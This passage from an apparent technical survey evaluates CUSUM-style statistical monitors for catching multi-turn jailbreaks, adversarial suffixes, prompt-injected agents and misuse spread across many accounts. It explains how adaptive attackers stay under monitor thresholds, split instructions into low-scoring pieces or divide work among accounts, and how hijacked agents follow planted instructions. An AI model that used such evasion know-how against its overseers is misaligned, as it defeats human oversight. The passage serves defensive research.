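With too few anchors, a monitor can misidentify the source of a change more often than not. In a test with an artificial change in the judge and a waiting period of 50 items, a monitor using 50 anchors scored once every 20 items wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs for replies. With 200 anchors scored every five items, it never made this error.

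For an agent monitor, the anchors would be recorded actions with human risk ratings. They should include attacks as well as normal work, since a judge could become lenient only towards attacks. Li pools the anchors from all topics, which makes it harder to detect a judge that has changed on only one kind of task. People also need to rate the anchors again when standards change. The rule reports a judge change even when the system has changed too, so that result alone should never clear an agent of suspicion.

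### Correcting automated scores with a few human labels

Anchors test the judge on old items. Human labels on a sample of new items measure more directly whether errors or harm have become more common. An alarm based on those labels would not go off if only the scores shifted.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many automated ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

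error rate = automated rate on unlabelled items + (human rate − automated rate on labelled items)

Suppose an automated judge marks 20% of the unlabelled items as errors. On the labelled items, it marks 18% as errors, while people mark 25%. The judge's error rate is therefore 7 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 27%. This estimate is right on average, however poor the judge is, as long as the labelled items are a random sample from the same stream.

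A better judge makes the estimate less noisy, so the method gives the automated labels more weight if they have correlated well with the human labels in the past. With 15 items without a human label for each item that has one, a correlation of 0.7 between the two kinds of label would cut the estimate's variance by nearly half.

The monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The lower bound holds simultaneously at all times. In the main experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was capped at 25%, which is loose for a security monitor.

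At each step, the monitor received one human label and 15 unlabelled items. In a question-answering test, the researchers made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate crossed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only human labels did so at about step 530. In an image-classification test, the error rate crossed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only human labels did so at about step 800. A method that used no human labels raised no alarm in this test.

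The automated labels shortened the delay by about 12% in one test and 20% in the other. Stronger labelling models shortened it more. In the question-answering test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

Averaging over the whole deployment makes the monitor slow to detect a change after a long normal period. In the question-answering test, errors rose after 200 normal steps, and the average took another 80 steps to cross the limit. After 2,000 normal steps, the same rise would take about 800 steps to cross it. The method is therefore better suited to detecting lasting declines in quality than sudden hijacks.

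Rare attacks are also hard to find by labelling. The fleet in the earlier example takes 500,000 actions a day, so labelling one in every 16 would require more than 31,000 labels a day. If people instead labelled 100 random actions a day and one action in 10,000 was harmful, they would see a harmful one about every 100 days. Labelling high-scoring actions more often would help, but the estimate would have to correct for the uneven sampling.

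### Outcomes that blocking hides

Some outcomes are missing because the monitor intervened. If it blocks a suspicious payment, nobody sees whether the money would have gone to an attacker. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in hospitals. When a model predicts that a patient is at high risk, doctors are more likely to give preventive treatment. If the patient then stays well, it is unclear whether the treatment worked or the prediction was wrong.

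Checking the model only on untreated patients would mostly test it on people with low predicted risks. An agent monitor has a similar problem if it is checked only on the actions it allows. In an invented example, 60 of 100 high-scoring actions are harmful, along with 9 of 900 low-scoring ones. If the monitor blocks all the high-scoring actions, only 1% of the actions that go ahead are harmful, compared with 6.9% overall. Relaxing the blocking rule would raise the observed rate of harm and could trigger an alarm, even though the agent had not changed.

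Feng and colleagues instead monitor how often harm occurs at each level of predicted risk. For an agent, the operator would track what share of the allowed actions with the same score are harmful. If that share rises from 2% to 5% among actions scored 0.2, the cause cannot be a change in how many high-scoring actions the monitor blocks.

This comparison is valid if, among actions with the same score, the decision to block is unrelated to whether the action is harmful. An automatic rule that uses only the score meets this condition. A human reviewer who knows more about the case may not, because the actions they allow will be safer than others with the same score. Feng and colleagues show that the comparison still works if this bias stays constant over time. It could fail if reviewers came to trust the monitor more and began blocking different cases.

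Their CUSUM must also estimate the model's initial performance. For each new patient, it uses an estimate based only on earlier patients, as in Lorden and Pollak's method, and it adjusts the alarm limits as the mix of patients changes. Data used to update the model must stay out of the monitoring data, or past outcomes would influence the predictions being tested.

In an application to nausea after surgery, the procedure raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a model that had not been updated. A continually retrained version adapted and remained well calibrated. The pandemic affected both patients and hospital care, so the alarm alone was not enough to determine the cause.

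If everyone at a given risk level is treated, no statistical method can recover what would have happened without treatment. Feng and colleagues' method can still limit false alarms in that case, but it is less able to detect real changes, and too much trust in the model can delay detection. Likewise, an agent monitor that blocks every action scored above 0.8 produces no evidence of whether those scores are still accurate. The operator can get some of that evidence by having people assess blocked actions from the record, or by letting a random sample continue in a sandbox where payments and messages have no real effect.

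## Can these methods catch an attack within a conversation or a prompt?

A jailbreak is an attempt to get help that a model's developer trained it to refuse. Researchers have tested CUSUM on jailbreaks that spread over several turns of a conversation and on jailbreaks that add a specially constructed passage to a single prompt. It detected most attacks of each kind, but it also flagged about 7% to 8% of harmless conversations and about a fifth of harmless prompts. These false-alarm rates might be acceptable for deciding what a stronger judge should read, but not for blocking users automatically.

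### Why single turns can look harmless

A follow-up question can be ordinary on its own and still complete a harmful request when read with the earlier questions. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) sorts 48,339 attacks by strategy. In the largest group, about half of the total, each turn may look harmless, and only the direction of the whole conversation reveals the intent.

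CUSUM can detect such an attack only if the judge scores its turns at least slightly above normal. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited one CUSUM-type monitor and found that it raised alarms in 12.1% of conversations with a successful jailbreak and 15.1% of those without one.

### SafeDream, step by step

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, combine CUSUM with a small network that simulates how a conversation might continue. Their monitor runs after each user message, before the model replies:

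1. It takes 3,584 numbers that the model computes while reading the conversation so far, and reduces them to 69. Five of these measure the model's state along directions that earlier research linked to refusing requests.
2. A small network turns the 69 numbers into a risk score r between 0 and 1. In training, its target was the share of three safety classifiers that flagged the model's reply as harmful.
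3. The monitor converts r into log-odds.
4. It subtracts κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and adds the result to a CUSUM:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + log-odds − κ)

The method raises an alarm when G reaches the threshold. Suppose κ is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.05. Three turns with risks of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50 would then add about 1, 2 and 3 to G, for a total of about 6.

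If G is high but below the threshold, the monitor runs its simulations. It builds eight continuations of three turns each from user messages drawn at random from past attacks, and eight more from harmless conversations. The network predicts only the 69 numbers for each future turn and generates no text, so it takes less than a tenth of a second. The monitor extends the CUSUM along every continuation and raises an alarm if the attack continuations end much higher on average than the harmless ones. The reasoning is that a model close to giving in to an attack should react strongly to further pressure.

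### Warning time before compliance

Yan and colleagues measure how many turns before compliance the alarm comes:

warning time = turn of compliance − turn of alarm

Compliance here means the first reply that at least two of the three classifiers flag. Checking whether an alarm comes before that reply suits conversations better than measuring detection delay, because many attacks have no clear change point and the operator mainly wants to be warned before the harmful reply.

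The tests used three collections of multi-turn attacks against one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table includes TARS, the baseline with the longest warning time on all three collections.

| Benchmark | Attacks caught by SafeDream | Harmless conversations flagged | Warning time (turns) | Warning time of TARS (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 | 0.38 |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 | 0.55 |
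| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 | 0.31 |

Five of the eight baselines were guardrails, which are classifiers that judge each turn separately. They flagged 11.5% to 23.8% of harmless conversations, and their average alarm came 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the model had complied. The other three, including TARS, retrain the model to resist attacks. For these, the researchers counted a refusal as an alarm, and the methods gave 0.23 to 0.55 turns of warning. TARS flagged fewer harmless conversations than SafeDream on every benchmark.

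SafeDream has one advantage in the comparison because its networks learned from other conversations in the same benchmarks, while the guardrails ran with their default settings. The definition of warning time also does not specify how to count missed attacks, even though SafeDream missed 8% to 11% of attacks.

The warning time also depends heavily on what counts as compliance. If a flag from one classifier is enough to count as compliance, SafeDream's alarm on XGuard-Train comes an average of 1.53 turns after the first harmful reply, instead of 1.11 turns before it. The baselines tested under this definition raised their alarms even later.

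Even with the stricter definition, the false-alarm rate is a problem. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the XGuard-Train results would mean that only about one alarm in 900 was real.

### What CUSUM and the simulations each contribute

Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system and repeated the XGuard-Train test.

| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Warning time (turns) |
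|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Simulated attacks only, no harmless continuations | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

The paper concludes that CUSUM suppresses false alarms and that the simulations provide the early warning. The version without CUSUM raised more false alarms, but it also caught more attacks and caught them sooner. Lowering an alarm threshold has the same three effects. Without a comparison at equal false-alarm rates, we cannot tell whether CUSUM improved the detector or only made it less likely to raise an alarm.

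The false-alarm rate was 7.9% with the simulations and 10.2% without them. Under the published alarm rule, simulations can only add alarms to those that CUSUM raises by itself, so the scores or the threshold must also have changed. Perhaps the scores changed because the risk network was no longer trained on simulated conversations, as it is in the full system. The table therefore doesn't show how much the simulations add at run time.

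Another test suggests that much of the information lies in the order of the turns. A network given the turns in sequence had an AUROC of 0.908, which fell to 0.633 when the researchers shuffled the turns. A network given each turn's 69 numbers separately had an AUROC of 0.517, close to chance. A plain sum is the same in any order, so the order of the turns affects CUSUM only through its reset. The part of the system that models the sequence probably matters more than the running total.

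### Is SafeDream's CUSUM optimal?

Moustakides's proof that CUSUM is optimal does not cover the version used in SafeDream, though Yan and colleagues cite it when they call CUSUM provably optimal. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and that the increments are log-likelihood ratios. SafeDream's risk score depends on the whole conversation so far, so evidence from the first turn affects every later score and the sum counts it repeatedly.

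Subtracting κ causes a separate problem, even if the risk network's probabilities are perfectly accurate. It makes the average increment zero in harmless conversations, as in a CUSUM without an allowance, so the sum tends to climb in those conversations too.

False alarms become more likely as conversations get longer. Suppose the increments in harmless conversations are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the threshold gives a false alarm in 8% of five-turn conversations. By a diffusion approximation, the false-alarm rate at the same threshold would be about 29% for ten turns, 61% for twenty and 93% for fifty. A positive allowance would slow this increase.

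Yan and colleagues' evaluation would not reveal the problem, because it included few long harmless conversations, if any. For each attack, they had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns, and XGuard-Train conversations average about five turns and SafeMTData conversations about nine.

Matching the lengths was still a good decision. In a diagnostic test in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), every attack had three turns and every harmless example had one. An accumulated risk score separated the two groups almost perfectly, but such a test cannot show whether accumulation helps, because the highest single-turn score also separated them almost perfectly and the number of turns alone did so perfectly.

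Long conversations may also change the scores themselves. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitored answer quality in dialogues and found that one of its measures declined from the first turn, even in dialogues with no planned change. Most detector settings could not meet a 5% false-alarm target on that measure. Scores computed from a model's internal state could drift similarly, so an operator using SafeDream should set the allowance above the normal average and calibrate the threshold on real conversations of every length.

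### CUSUM within a single prompt

An adversarial suffix is a passage that an algorithm constructs and adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. Early suffixes looked like gibberish, so a filter could detect them by their high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. Newer ones read fluently. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead for a lasting rise in entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

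H = −Σ p log p

The sum covers every token that could come next, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compute the baseline from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions at the start of every request. They take the median entropy of the prompt and estimate the spread from the median distance to it, so that a few extreme tokens have little effect. They then run a one-sided CUSUM over the standardised entropies of the user's text, with k = 0 and the threshold that maximises F1 on the training data.

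The benchmark had 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 harmless prompts. The researchers chose harmless prompts with the same spread of perplexity as the fluent attacks, which made perplexity over the whole prompt useless as a detector. The main baseline was windowed perplexity, which splits the prompt into windows of 1 to 20 tokens and scores it by the most surprising window. The table gives F1 scores, using the best window size for each model. A rule that flagged every prompt would score 0.67.

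| Model | Windowed perplexity | CUSUM, k = −0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With k = 0, CUSUM matched or beat windowed perplexity on all six models, but some margins were small compared with the variation between test splits. On Vicuna-13B, CUSUM led by 0.03, while its score had a standard deviation of 0.11 across splits. With k = 0.5, CUSUM did worse than windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models.

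Surprisingly, a smaller allowance works better, and a negative one works best. One possible reason is that ordinary user text has lower entropy than the system prompt. Normal scores would then average below zero, so the sum would tend to fall even with k = 0. The frequent resets on harmless prompts support this explanation. Prompt length could also explain the result. A negative allowance adds to the sum at every token, which tends to give longer prompts higher sums, and the suffix makes an attack prompt longer. The benchmark matched perplexity but not length, so its results can't rule this out.

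In a test on LLaMA-2-7B, accumulating evidence across tokens improved detection more than the choice of score did. CUSUM had an F1 of 0.82 on token entropies, compared with 0.70 for a rule that used only the highest single value. When both methods used each token's surprise (its negative log-probability) instead, the F1 scores were 0.87 and 0.73. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy despite its lower F1 scores because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

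CUSUM also located the suffix well. On LLaMA-2-7B, every alarm on an attack prompt came inside the suffix. Windowed perplexity often raised its alarm on a window that contained both part of the suffix and text before it.

About 20% of the prompts that CUSUM flagged were harmless. This figure and its F1 score imply that it flagged roughly a fifth of all harmless prompts, because the researchers chose the threshold by F1. CUSUM lost its advantage over windowed perplexity on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers left one attack method out of the data used to set the threshold and then tested on that method, CUSUM with k = 0 had average F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. These scores are low partly because attacks were a smaller share of those test sets.

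A more promising use is to decide which prompts need a stronger judge. On a separate set of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues sent only prompts with a high CUSUM score to the safety classifier LLaMA Guard. This cut calls to LLaMA Guard's first version by 42%. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, but precision rose from 77% to 81%. They picked the best threshold on these same prompts, so the reduction in calls may be smaller on new traffic.

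Unlike Yan and colleagues, they do not claim that their method is optimal. They state that entropy is not a likelihood ratio and that neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent. They tested only suffixes in the user's own prompt and left instructions hidden in web pages or tool results to future work.

### Peak + Accumulation

Some monitors accumulate evidence with simpler rules. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, scores conversations without calling a language model. Fixed text patterns look for suspicious phrases, such as a claim that an administrator has approved the request, and give each user turn a score between 0 and 1. The conversation's score is

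highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1)

The monitor adds 0.2 to a conversation's total if its scores keep rising and 0.7 if the user keeps repeating nearly the same message. It blocks the request when the total reaches 0.7.

Corll argues against averaging because four turns scored 0.5 have an average of 0.5, the same as one such turn, and so never reach the threshold of 0.7. His formula gives the four turns a score of 0.95. But the problem is using the same threshold for an average as for a single score. An EWMA chart avoids this by setting tighter limits for the average.

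The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them real ChatGPT chats. The false-alarm rate is more credible than the catch rate, because Corll assembled 579 of the attacks from phrases in the same categories that the detector looks for, which made them unusually easy to match. Increasing the weight on the share of matching turns from 0.375 to 0.400 raised the catch rate from 77% to 90%, because a group of these similar attacks reached 0.7 at once. Corll says he tuned the settings on separate data, but the tuning chart lists the same numbers of conversations as the final test and gives the same result at the chosen setting.

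Corll's detector caught none of the attacks in SafeMTData because they contain no suspicious phrases, and he treats them as outside the method's scope. SafeDream caught 89.7% of them. Harmless opening turns can also hide an attack from Corll's detector. If six harmless turns come before four that each score 0.5 in a single category, the total is only 0.68. A CUSUM with a suitable allowance would stay near zero during the harmless turns and start rising at the seventh turn.

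### THRD

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use a language model to rate the current message from 1 to 5. Two further judgements come from the previous turn: whether the conversation as a whole looks like an attack, and whether the model's last reply could help someone cause harm. With R for the rating and H for the combined weight of the two warnings, the score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

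Past warnings therefore get full weight when the current message looks harmless and no weight when it has the highest risk rating. The score also rises by a fixed amount if it has not fallen over three turns. The model answers under safety restrictions when the score is above 2.0, and refuses the current message and all later ones when it is above 3.5.

The formula keeps no running total, although Ma and colleagues describe the method as accumulating risk. Earlier turns affect the score mainly because the language model rereads the conversation at every turn.

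THRD reduced the success rates of two automated multi-turn attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. On Qwen, it first refused at turn 1 in 18% of the attacks, at turn 2 in 56% and later in 26%. In one test on Llama, removing the judgement of the whole conversation raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 26%.

THRD raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. These prompts were single messages, so the test did not measure how often the history judgement causes false alarms in long harmless conversations. Such a false alarm would be serious because the refusal is permanent. The checks also take about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one consumer graphics card.

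### Judges that read the whole conversation

Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, tested judges on 14,038 conversations with an average of nine turns.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B reading the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Simple average over all turns, then a classifier | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
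| Hu and colleagues' own detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Hu and colleagues' detector encodes each turn separately and learns how the turns relate. It uses the same encoder as the simple average, so its large advantage over that method comes from how it combines the turns. Its advantage over Claude is less certain to carry over to other data, because it was trained on 98,626 conversations that included many of the same kinds of attack. All the detectors read the conversation up to the last user message, so the results don't show how early they could detect an attack.

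### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares CUSUM, an EWMA, a running maximum and a full-context judge on the same conversations. The LLaMA-2-7B test comes closest. In that test, CUSUM beat the highest single value on the same token scores, but the test covered only single prompts and did not include an EWMA. SafeDream's version without CUSUM had a different false-alarm rate from the full system, and THRD's baselines were defences designed for single messages.

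A fair test would give the three accumulation rules the same turn-by-turn scores and set every detector to the same false-alarm rate on harmless conversations of varied length. The result would probably depend on how much of the conversation the judge is given. CUSUM should help most when the judge is given one turn at a time and scores each turn of an attack slightly high. If the judge is given the whole conversation so far at each turn, a simple threshold may work as well as CUSUM, as some of Schirmer and colleagues' results suggest.

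## Can these methods catch an agent that is hijacked or begins to fail during deployment?

A hijacked agent can do damage outside the conversation, for example by sending a payment, editing a file or sharing a document, so a monitor can score the agent's actions as well as its text. In the experiments so far, accumulating these scores greatly reduced the harm from attacks that continued over many tasks. It helped much less in runs of four to eight tasks, and it could not prevent the first harmful action.

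### Counting violations in AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Gao used, has four simulated settings: banking, Slack, travel and office work. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes how each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. The benchmark then checks the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls to determine whether the attack succeeded.

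In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) tested two monitors on the banking tasks. Singh argues for monitoring after release because an agent that an attacker leaves alone until testing ends can pass any test that a normal agent would pass. Each monitor receives one yes-or-no observation per task, indicating whether the agent violated a security goal.

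The "fixed" monitor compares a normal violation rate of 0.05 with a single alternative of 0.50. Each violation adds log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30 to the evidence total, and each clean task subtracts log(0.95/0.50) = 0.64. The alarm threshold is log 20 = 3.00, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Two violations in a row at the start trigger the alarm because they bring the total to 4.61, while a single violation leaves it below the threshold.

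This is an SPRT with only an upper boundary, so the sum never resets at zero and earlier good behaviour delays the alarm. Two violations in a row trigger it only if at most two clean tasks came before them. After 20 clean tasks the sum is −12.8, and seven violations in a row are needed to trigger the alarm. A CUSUM with the same increments and threshold would raise an alarm after any two violations in a row, but it would also give a false alarm about every 160 tasks if the normal violation rate were 5%.

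The other monitor, a mixture, averages the likelihood ratios for many violation rates between 0.05 and 1 and raises an alarm when the average reaches 20. A violation on the first task brings the average to 10.5, so this monitor also needs more than one violation to raise an alarm.

### Replaying recorded streams

Singh first ran both monitors on recorded streams, stopping the agent permanently at the first alarm. In the four-task streams, the attacker was active from the start. In the eight-task streams, the attacker was either a program that began attacking after a fixed delay or a language model that received noisy hints about whether testing had ended and chose when to attack. In table cells with two figures, the first is for the fixed monitor.

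| Recorded streams | Violations per stream, no monitor | Alarms | Streams with no alarm | Mean delay (tasks) | Violations prevented per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 attacked, four tasks | 2.00 | 31, 25 | 17, 23 | 2.68, 2.36 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| 50 with a model choosing the timing, eight tasks | 1.72 | 17, 14 | 33, 36 | 6.00, 6.64 | 0.18, 0.14 |
| 50 with a fixed delay, eight tasks | 2.06 | 22, 22 | 28, 28 | 5.41, 5.86 | 0.54, 0.42 |
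| 48 unattacked, four tasks | 0 | 0, 0 | 48, 48 | – | – |

In the four-task streams, 1.56 of the 2.00 violations still happened under either monitor. The mixture had a shorter average delay in these streams, but that average leaves out streams with no alarm, and the mixture had six more of those than the other monitor. The shorter delay therefore does not mean the mixture was faster.

With zero false alarms in 48 streams, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% per stream, at 95% confidence, so the result cannot confirm the 5% limit, even for streams of only four tasks. The test was also easy, because the unattacked agent committed no violations for the monitor to count.

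### A live test against an attacker who knew the rule

In the live test, GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the attacker. Before each of 24 tasks, it decided whether to plant an instruction for an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. In the monitored runs, it had access to the monitor's exact rule and the current value of the evidence. Singh ran each condition 48 times on matched tasks.

| Condition | Runs stopped | Violations per run | Tasks executed per run | Tasks attacked |
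|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 12.00 | 24.00 | 99% |
| Fixed monitor | 38 | 4.71 | 16.69 | 58% |
| Mixture monitor | 45 | 3.81 | 12.21 | 68% |
| No attack, both monitors running | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 0% |

The mixture monitor cut violations by 68%, but the agent executed only about half of its tasks. Stopping early explains most of the improvement. At the unmonitored rate of one violation per two tasks, the 12.21 tasks it executed would have produced about 6.1 violations. The further drop to 3.81 came mainly from the attacker holding back to keep the evidence low. Compared with the fixed monitor, the mixture prevented 0.9 more violations per run and left 4.5 more tasks undone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the tasks and how soon someone can safely restart the agent.

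The fixed monitor's sum rises on average only if the agent commits violations in more than 21.8% of tasks. A patient attacker can stay below that rate for a long time, and this weakness matters more in long deployments. Singh proves that the mixture limits the number of violations above the 5% rate, whatever the attacker does. For 24 tasks that limit is about 12, but the unmonitored attack caused only 10.8 more violations than the 5% rate would, so the guarantee becomes useful only in longer deployments.

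Both monitors also received error-free labels from the benchmark showing whether a violation had occurred, whereas a deployed monitor usually has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Singh has not released the code or the records of individual runs, so other researchers cannot yet check the results in detail.

The attack also succeeded unusually often. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models on AgentDojo, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Standard injections succeeded on the first attempt in 0% to 2.2% of cases. "Near-target" injections, which aim for an outcome close to the one the user wanted, led to incorrect results in 3.4% to 16.4% of cases. All these rates are below 21.8%, so the fixed monitor's sum would tend to fall during such attacks.

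The monitors need two violations to raise an alarm partly because they assume that a normal agent violates a security goal in 5% of tasks. The unattacked agent committed no violations in the live test's 1,152 tasks, which puts its true rate below about 0.26% with 95% confidence. If the monitors assumed 0.26% instead, one violation would add 5.3 to the evidence, and a CUSUM with the same threshold would raise an alarm immediately. If the true rate were as high as 0.26%, this CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 385 tasks.

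### When the evidence comes from a judge

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested CUSUM on a classifier's scores rather than on verified violations. The classifier gave each event in an agent's run, such as a user message or a tool result, a score between 0 and 1. On its own, the classifier would flag any event that scored 0.50 or more. In the main test, the attacker spread instructions over four events, each scoring below 0.50.

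Corll set the allowance to the median score of normal events, about 0.43. An event just below the flagging limit then adds about 0.07 to the sum, and an event below 0.43 adds nothing. He measured how much the four attack passages raised the highest CUSUM value in a run, and compared this with the effect of four harmless passages.

In tasks where the attack tried to copy a code repository to an outside location, attack passages raised the accumulated sum by a median of 0.042, compared with 0.015 for harmless ones. A randomly chosen attack raised the sum more than a randomly chosen harmless insertion 71% of the time. The same comparison using the highest single score in the run gave 42%, no better than chance, so the sum showed a difference that the highest score did not.

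The result did not hold on a wider set of file, download and shopping tasks. The classifier gave attack passages a median score of 0.41, no higher than it gave harmless ones, and the CUSUM did not rise in any of the three attacked runs. At every allowance Corll tried, from 0.25 to 0.50, the attack passages accumulated no more than the harmless ones. He concludes that accumulation can amplify a small difference in scores but cannot create one.

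The negative result is more reliable than the positive one because it follows from how CUSUM works. The positive result is based on four attacked runs from three tasks and could easily be due to chance. Corll points out that running the same three tasks with more models would not help much, because the runs would share the same structure and so would not be independent.

### Failures without an attacker

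Agents also fail by accident, for example by repeating a step endlessly, losing track of the goal or building on a tool's faulty output. These failures do not adapt to the monitor, so past failures are a reasonable guide to future ones. But a detection rate measured on accidental failures is weak evidence of how well the monitor will catch attacks, because an attacker can study the monitor and keep each step looking ordinary.

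In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey used CUSUM to detect accidental failures. The monitor accumulates the error in the next-step predictions described earlier. It keeps a separate CUSUM for the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens and the data on its actions. It raises an alarm when the highest of the three passes a threshold set using healthy runs. Averaging the three together could hide a change in the uncertainty data, which make up only four of the 43 numbers recorded for each step.

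Dubey inserted faults into runs of several agents and measured how often the main monitor detected them. The detection rate varied widely between collections of runs.

| Inserted fault | Share detected, lowest to highest collection |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same step | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| An abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
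| The wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was better at detecting strange behaviour than at detecting bad data that the agent accepted without changing its behaviour. Dubey therefore added nine features that describe the content of tool results, such as how well a result matches the query. In the best version, these features raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. Slow goal drift remained hard to detect for every monitor based on surprise, because each step was predictable from the ones before it.

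The thresholds did not carry over from one model to another. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B flagged 75% of healthy runs by Llama 3.1 8B and ranked failures no better than chance. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised its AUROC to 0.885.

Natural failures were harder to detect than the inserted ones. In 30 runs with no inserted faults, the agent failed 11 times, and in seven of those it stopped silently without finishing. The monitors caught one of the three runs in which it made up a figure. Even when Dubey recalibrated them for these conditions, they flagged 36% of healthy runs. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven silent stops and raised no false alarms.

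Two simple checks also did better than the monitor in a direct comparison. One recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results it received, and the other confirms that the agent made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. Dubey wrote the checks after studying failures in the same set of runs, but they still caught 93% of failures in 120 new runs, with no false alarms. Such checks work only when the operator can specify the task's result or required steps.

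### What repair adds

Dubey also tested whether a run can be corrected after an alarm. The system returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed and let it continue. This corrected 45% of 55 wrong runs. Rerunning from the same point without an explanation corrected 16%, so much of the gain came from the message. Giving the agent the values the check had found worked no better than naming the check.

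Across all 120 runs, repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. The simple checks had selected the runs to repair, so this improvement is not evidence for CUSUM. In a separate test of 25 runs, every alarm from the behavioural monitor led to a repair attempt, but rerunning fixed only one type of fault, an abrupt change of goal, in four of five runs.

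A rerun cannot help if a broken tool returns the same bad result again. Likewise, a hijacked agent may reread the planted instruction and follow it again. The operator has to find and remove the instruction before restarting the agent, and may also need to cancel payments or replace passwords. Automatic repair is therefore much better suited to accidental failures than to attacks.

### When misuse is divided among accounts

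The methods so far use evidence from a single agent's run, but an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts leaves too little evidence in any one of them. Suppose a harmful project takes 40 actions, which score on average one standard deviation above normal. If they all came from one account, the CUSUM from the running example would raise an alarm after about eight. With two actions in each of 20 accounts, each account's sum would rise by only about 1, below the threshold of 4. In a pooled stream of 500,000 actions a day, the 40 would be too few to detect.

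The operator needs a stream that groups related actions and excludes most unrelated ones. Unrelated actions would dilute the rise in risk scores, as they do when a whole fleet's scores are pooled.

Misuse on this scale has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies tried to copy Claude's capabilities by training their own models on its answers. The companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

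Linking one user's sessions can reveal a pattern that no single session shows. The detector in *Magnet* (2026) tracks how many components of a known kind of attack a user has obtained across separate conversations. However, an attacker can divide the components among several accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group requests by content instead of by user. Their monitor works in four steps:

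1. A language model gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The monitor computes an embedding of the request and its context, and uses it to place the request with similar ones from all accounts.
3. The monitor keeps the most suspicious examples in each group and adds up a fixed number of the highest scores.
4. If the total is high enough and enough of the individual scores are high, a second language model reads the examples together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

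A single very suspicious request can also go straight to the second model.

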